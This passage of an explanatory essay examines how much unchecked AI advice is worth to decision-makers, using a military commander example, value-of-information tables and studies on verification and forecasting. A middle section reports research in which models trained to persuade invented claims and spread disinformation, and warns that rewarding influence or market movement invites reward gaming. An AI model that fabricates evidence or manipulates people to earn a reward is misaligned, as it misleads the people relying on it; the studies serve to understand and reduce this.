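If she knew which kind of AI she had, she would follow a good one and ignore a dud, gaining 2.3 on average. A conclusive test is therefore worth 0.85 a night. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

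| Her confidence that the AI is good | Worth of its warnings | Worth if she knew which it was | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 27% | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 2.30 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 3.97 | 4.14 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 4.60 | 4.60 | 0 |

Below about 27 percent confidence, she should ignore the warnings, because the chance of an attack after one is under her 20 percent threshold. Even if the AI is the same in every row, its value to her ranges from 0 to 4.6 depending on how much she trusts it. Decision value can't replace an estimate of reliability, because it is calculated from that estimate. Anyone who puts a value on unchecked answers has assumed a reliability, even if they didn't state it.

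If the commander learns each morning whether anyone attacked, she can improve her estimate quickly. Starting from even odds, one correct warning raises her confidence to 82 percent, and one missed attack lowers it to 19 percent, low enough that she should stop listening. She would typically be 95 percent sure after about a month, or after about six years if attacks came on only one night in 1,000.

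If the AI's good record comes from another base, the 50 percent is her confidence that the record also holds at hers. Further tests at the other base would measure the record more precisely but would not show whether it holds at her base.

If she can never check her conclusion, she may be tempted to treat other people's agreement as a check. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper about scientists who use AI to write papers, shows that this can fail because everyone who reads the same AI summary shares its errors. Suppose careful authors are right 80 percent of the time and the others copy the AI. Once more than 37.5 percent of papers are copies, the majority view is right exactly when the AI is, however many papers there are.

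She could also measure the AI's value without scoring any warnings. Each evening she could toss a coin to decide whether to use it, and later compare her average losses on the two kinds of night. The Kenyan trial of AI advice did something similar, comparing patients' results rather than relying on whether each piece of advice was right. But she would need about 420 nights of each kind to reliably detect a gain of 4.6, compared with about a month of scoring warnings against attacks. The method also requires a repeated choice with visible results, so it can't be used for a single decision about war.

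For one-off choices, an agency can at least tell the consumer how much evidence about the case supports an estimate. If nobody can learn more, a speculative estimate and a well-supported one that give the same probability should lead to the same choice, as with the estimates about bin Laden.

Friedman and Zeckhauser note that many people think the difference matters when the choice would harm someone. Courts tell juries to disregard hearsay because it might convince them without being reliable. Friedman and Zeckhauser say one of the main flaws in the intelligence before the 2003 Iraq war was that published reports did not make clear how much the conclusion relied on analysts' prior beliefs. An official who ordered a raid because of an AI's answer that no one could check could face the same criticism, even if the raid had a positive expected value.

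### Deciding what to check

Someone who doesn't know how reliable an AI is can still use the calculation to find the most its answers could be worth. Perfect information is worth 8 a night to the commander, so if a supplier asks for 10 a night, she can refuse without testing the product.

Value-of-information analysis also identifies tests that aren't worth running. A commander whose alerts cost 50 would ignore even a good AI, so testing whether the AI is good has no value to her.

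*Who Should Verify?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a group deciding whether to have a second AI review the first one's draft answers. The choice of reviewer matters, because two models that each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own differed by 51 correct answers when they reviewed a third model's drafts. To find out whether a reviewer helps, the group can pay for the correct answers to some questions. But if the reviewer agrees with the draft, the group releases the same answer with or without the review, so the correct answer can't affect the comparison. Suppose a review costs 1, a correct answer costs 4 and the reviewer agrees three times in four. Paying for the correct answer only after a disagreement costs an average of 2 per question, including the review, instead of 5 if the group pays for it every time.

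When an agency can't check everything, the calculation shows where checking would help most. Suppose the commander can send a patrol to find out for certain whether an attack is coming that night. The table shows the most she should give up for that information.

| What she believes about the AI | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| It is good | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| Even odds | 14.3 | 5.0 |
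| It is a dud | 8.0 | 8.0 |

If a patrol costs 6 and she thinks the odds are even, she should send one after every warning and none when there is no warning. If she knows the AI is useless, she should ignore it and send a patrol every night. Checking a warning is most useful when she half trusts the AI, because without checking she would order many unnecessary alerts.

*AI-Augmented Research* gives a rule for when to check an answer. Let V be the value of using a correct answer, D the harm from using a wrong one, and c the cost of checking. Checking is better than ignoring the answer if the chance that it is right is above c/V, and better than trusting it if that chance is below 1 − c/D. If V and D are both 100 and checking costs 10, a reader should check answers that are between 10 and 90 percent likely to be right, ignore less likely ones and trust more likely ones. With the same V and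 D, checking is never strictly the best choice if it costs 50 or more.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking AI's work limits its use more than its error rate does. An AI that copies figures out of forms can pay for itself even if someone checks everything, because checking a figure takes much less time than finding it. When the work is mostly judgment, checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Most intelligence assessments are closer to judgment, so they are expensive to check.

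*The Checking Problem* advises buyers to ask whether a tool flags its own errors and whether they can trace its citations, rather than how accurate it is. Buyers can also run the same input three times and look up the cited passages, which takes little effort. These tests can expose a bad tool, but one that gives the same wrong answer three times with genuine citations will still pass.

Another approach is to reduce the work of checking. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that confirming a specific error can be easier than finding one. Its system, OSVerify, proposes errors in a solution and then tests each one repeatedly. It aims to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while limiting how many right ones it rejects, so that experts have fewer to read. It found errors in published papers that their authors later confirmed, and helped to resolve three open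 conjectures in the Langlands programme, a branch of mathematics. Intelligence assessments contain fewer errors that can be confirmed this way, though a system could look for a misread source or a contradiction between two paragraphs.

People and AI systems also have to follow the rule. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed drafts written by another AI. According to its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the error rate was above the cost–loss threshold of 4.5 percent (27 out of 600 minutes).

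The reviewer checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common. But in nearly every review it checked either everything or nothing, switching near the point where the costs broke even, although partial checks would have been worth something. In one test on 20 sets of documents, a cheaper model with a reviewer and a stronger model working alone both let through no errors, but the cheaper model with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. A buyer should find out what a better source would cost before paying for checks.

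### When influence earns the reward

An agency that can't see whether an answer was right can still see whether it changed a decision. But more influence can mean lower decision value, so an agency that rewards a supplier or trains an AI for changing decisions could easily end up encouraging worse ones. If the commander trusted the AI completely and it warned her every night, it would always change her decision. She would spend 20 a night on alerts instead of losing an average of 10 without them, so the AI would be worth −10 a night.

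In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from this kind of reward, using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small language model played the prosecutor and tried to persuade a juror, played by another AI, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims it made up. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and based the reward almost entirely on how far the juror's belief in guilt rose.

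When a juror started with a 10 percent belief in guilt, the smaller of the two main models raised that belief by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The models also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated markets, elections and social media. Training that raised sales by 6.3 percent came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and training that raised a candidate's vote share by 4.9 percent came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

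Both experiments used AI audiences, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on 76,977 people in Britain. In one condition, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. For open-source models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would make 30 percent of claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

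These studies rewarded persuasion toward a fixed conclusion. An agency that rewarded its AI for any change of decision would not favor a particular answer, but the AI would still gain by making every answer sound like a reason to change the decision.

One reply is that the false claims are a by-product that developers could remove. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for this. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and telling one model to use invented information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Wei and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to remove false claims. Instructions about which tactics to avoid had less and less effect as training went on. Models trained to spot invented claims became almost perfect at it but hardly changed how they argued. Subtracting points for each dishonest or coercive tactic cut the number of such tactics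 by more than half and reduced coercion more than distortion, but the models became only about a quarter more persuasive than at the start.

The penalty relied on another model that could compare each claim with the evidence. An agency could make the same comparison for questions that nobody can ever answer, because a checker can tell whether a report invents a source without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Tradecraft standards already include this kind of check.

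Such a check would not catch an AI that persuades without making anything up. Suppose an AI always knows whether an attack is coming, but its reward depends on how many alerts the commander orders. It warns before every attack and on 43 percent of quiet nights, and she knows these rates. The chance of an attack after a warning is 20.5 percent, just above her threshold for ordering an alert, so she is right to order one each time. The AI changes her decision on nearly half of all nights without misleading her, but it is worth only 0.26 a night to her, compared with 8 if it passed on everything it knew.

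Economists call the study of such strategies Bayesian persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can teach small models principles this theory predicts. After training against a single AI audience, the models also became better at persuading others, but they remained less persuasive than the leading models.

Another reply is that influence is not bad in itself, since information can't improve a decision without changing it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a person or an AI tried to steer their answers. People who took the quiz alone got about 70 percent right. Persuaders who argued for the right answers raised that score, while human persuaders who argued for wrong answers lowered it to 62 percent. The AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was more persuasive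 than people in both directions. This supports rewarding influence that leads to better answers, but identifying that influence requires knowing the right answers.

The most promising reply is to delay the reward until the consequences are visible. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a shopping chatbot. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, before they have used what they bought. The researchers instead simulated what happened after the purchase, then had an AI stand-in for the customer rate the chatbot. They tested chatbots trained each way on 200 people and scored the true result from −1, for an item that lacked a feature the buyer needed, to 1, for the cheapest suitable item.

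| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | True result | Buyers who regretted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differed, so an agency that relied on its readers' satisfaction would have missed the difference between the two chatbots.

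Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. This could partly help with questions that nobody can check. But if the simulation wrongly assumes that an enemy never attacks in winter, a system trained on it may learn to give honest-sounding but badly mistaken advice about winter. In the shop, the researchers had a complete list of each product's features, but an agency simulating a foreign government would have to supply its own beliefs about that government, and those beliefs may be what it wants the AI to test.

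### Ranking questions by how far the answers would move a forecast

When a question can't be answered for decades, an agency could look for earlier events that would change its forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute's staff interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. They asked each one which earlier events would most change their estimate. The staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions, such as whether AI systems will lock large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing by 2030.

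Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their forecast of extinction. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent, thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a warning sign by 2030, and would raise his forecast to 5 percent if the sign appeared. If it did not appear, his forecast would have to fall to about 0.56 percent to keep the average at 1 percent. By the researchers' main measure, learning whether the sign appeared would remove about 9 percent of his uncertainty.

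The best question from the interviews scored 6.3 percent, and the best of ten popular AI questions from public forecasting sites scored 0.28 percent. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because people who use forecasting sites usually aren't trying to write questions that bear on extinction.

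The measure that McCaslin and colleagues call "value of information" is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Robinson also used for the tanker off Somalia. It can be calculated without reference to any decision, so it is not a measure of decision value. In the example, a government that saw the warning sign would never forecast a chance of disaster above 5 percent. It would gain nothing from the sign if it would take some precaution only above 10 percent, but it could gain if its threshold were 3 percent.

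The scores also depend on who gives the estimates. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, while experts who were worried about AI put it at about 17 percent. The experts' highest-scoring question was whether, by 2070, developers would still have no AI with both human-like general ability and good results on safety tests. It scored 14.7 percent using the experts' estimates and 0.37 percent using the superforecasters'. Only four to six experts rated each question, so one person could change the ranking.

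We also don't know whether people can make such forecasts. The researchers say there is little evidence that forecasts for more than five years ahead are accurate. People found it hard to say what they would believe if an event happened, and their first answers often contradicted each other. In 2030, the researchers could partly check this by asking the same people whether their forecasts changed as much as they had expected. Until then, anyone can forecast extinction and four of the most informative questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public forecasting series that runs until 2100.

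Three of the institute's researchers and colleagues at the University of Chicago have since automated the idea and shortened the wait. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events. For each question, eight AI models wrote a smaller one that should have an answer within a given 30-day period. A model's score was the average movement in the betting odds around the time the answers to its questions came in.

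The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Picking moments at random scored 0.007, and picking the largest movement in each period with hindsight scored 0.129. Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 clearly beat random timing. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the latest ones could not be tested on past events because their training data might include the outcomes.

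Small differences in wording changed a question's score substantially. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, Polymarket took bets on whether any would come back by the end of the year. One model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The first scored 0.135 bits because the odds moved sharply on the day of the arrests. The second scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when the odds already reflected the news.

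Dai and colleagues report scores only for whole models because no one can observe the value of a single question. That value depends on how the odds would have moved after a yes and after a no, and only one of those happens. The average is a fair estimate if the odds are right on average, as they were in the paper's data. But a movement toward the wrong answer adds as much to the score as an equal movement toward the right one.

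Other forecasters generally did better when they learned the answers to the models' questions, and the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions helped them most. GPT-5.4 came third on market movement, but the answers to its questions improved the other forecasters' predictions only modestly. Many of its high-scoring questions were about public announcements, which moved the odds but were weaker evidence of what would eventually happen. If developers trained a model to maximise its market movement score, it might learn to ask about announcements.
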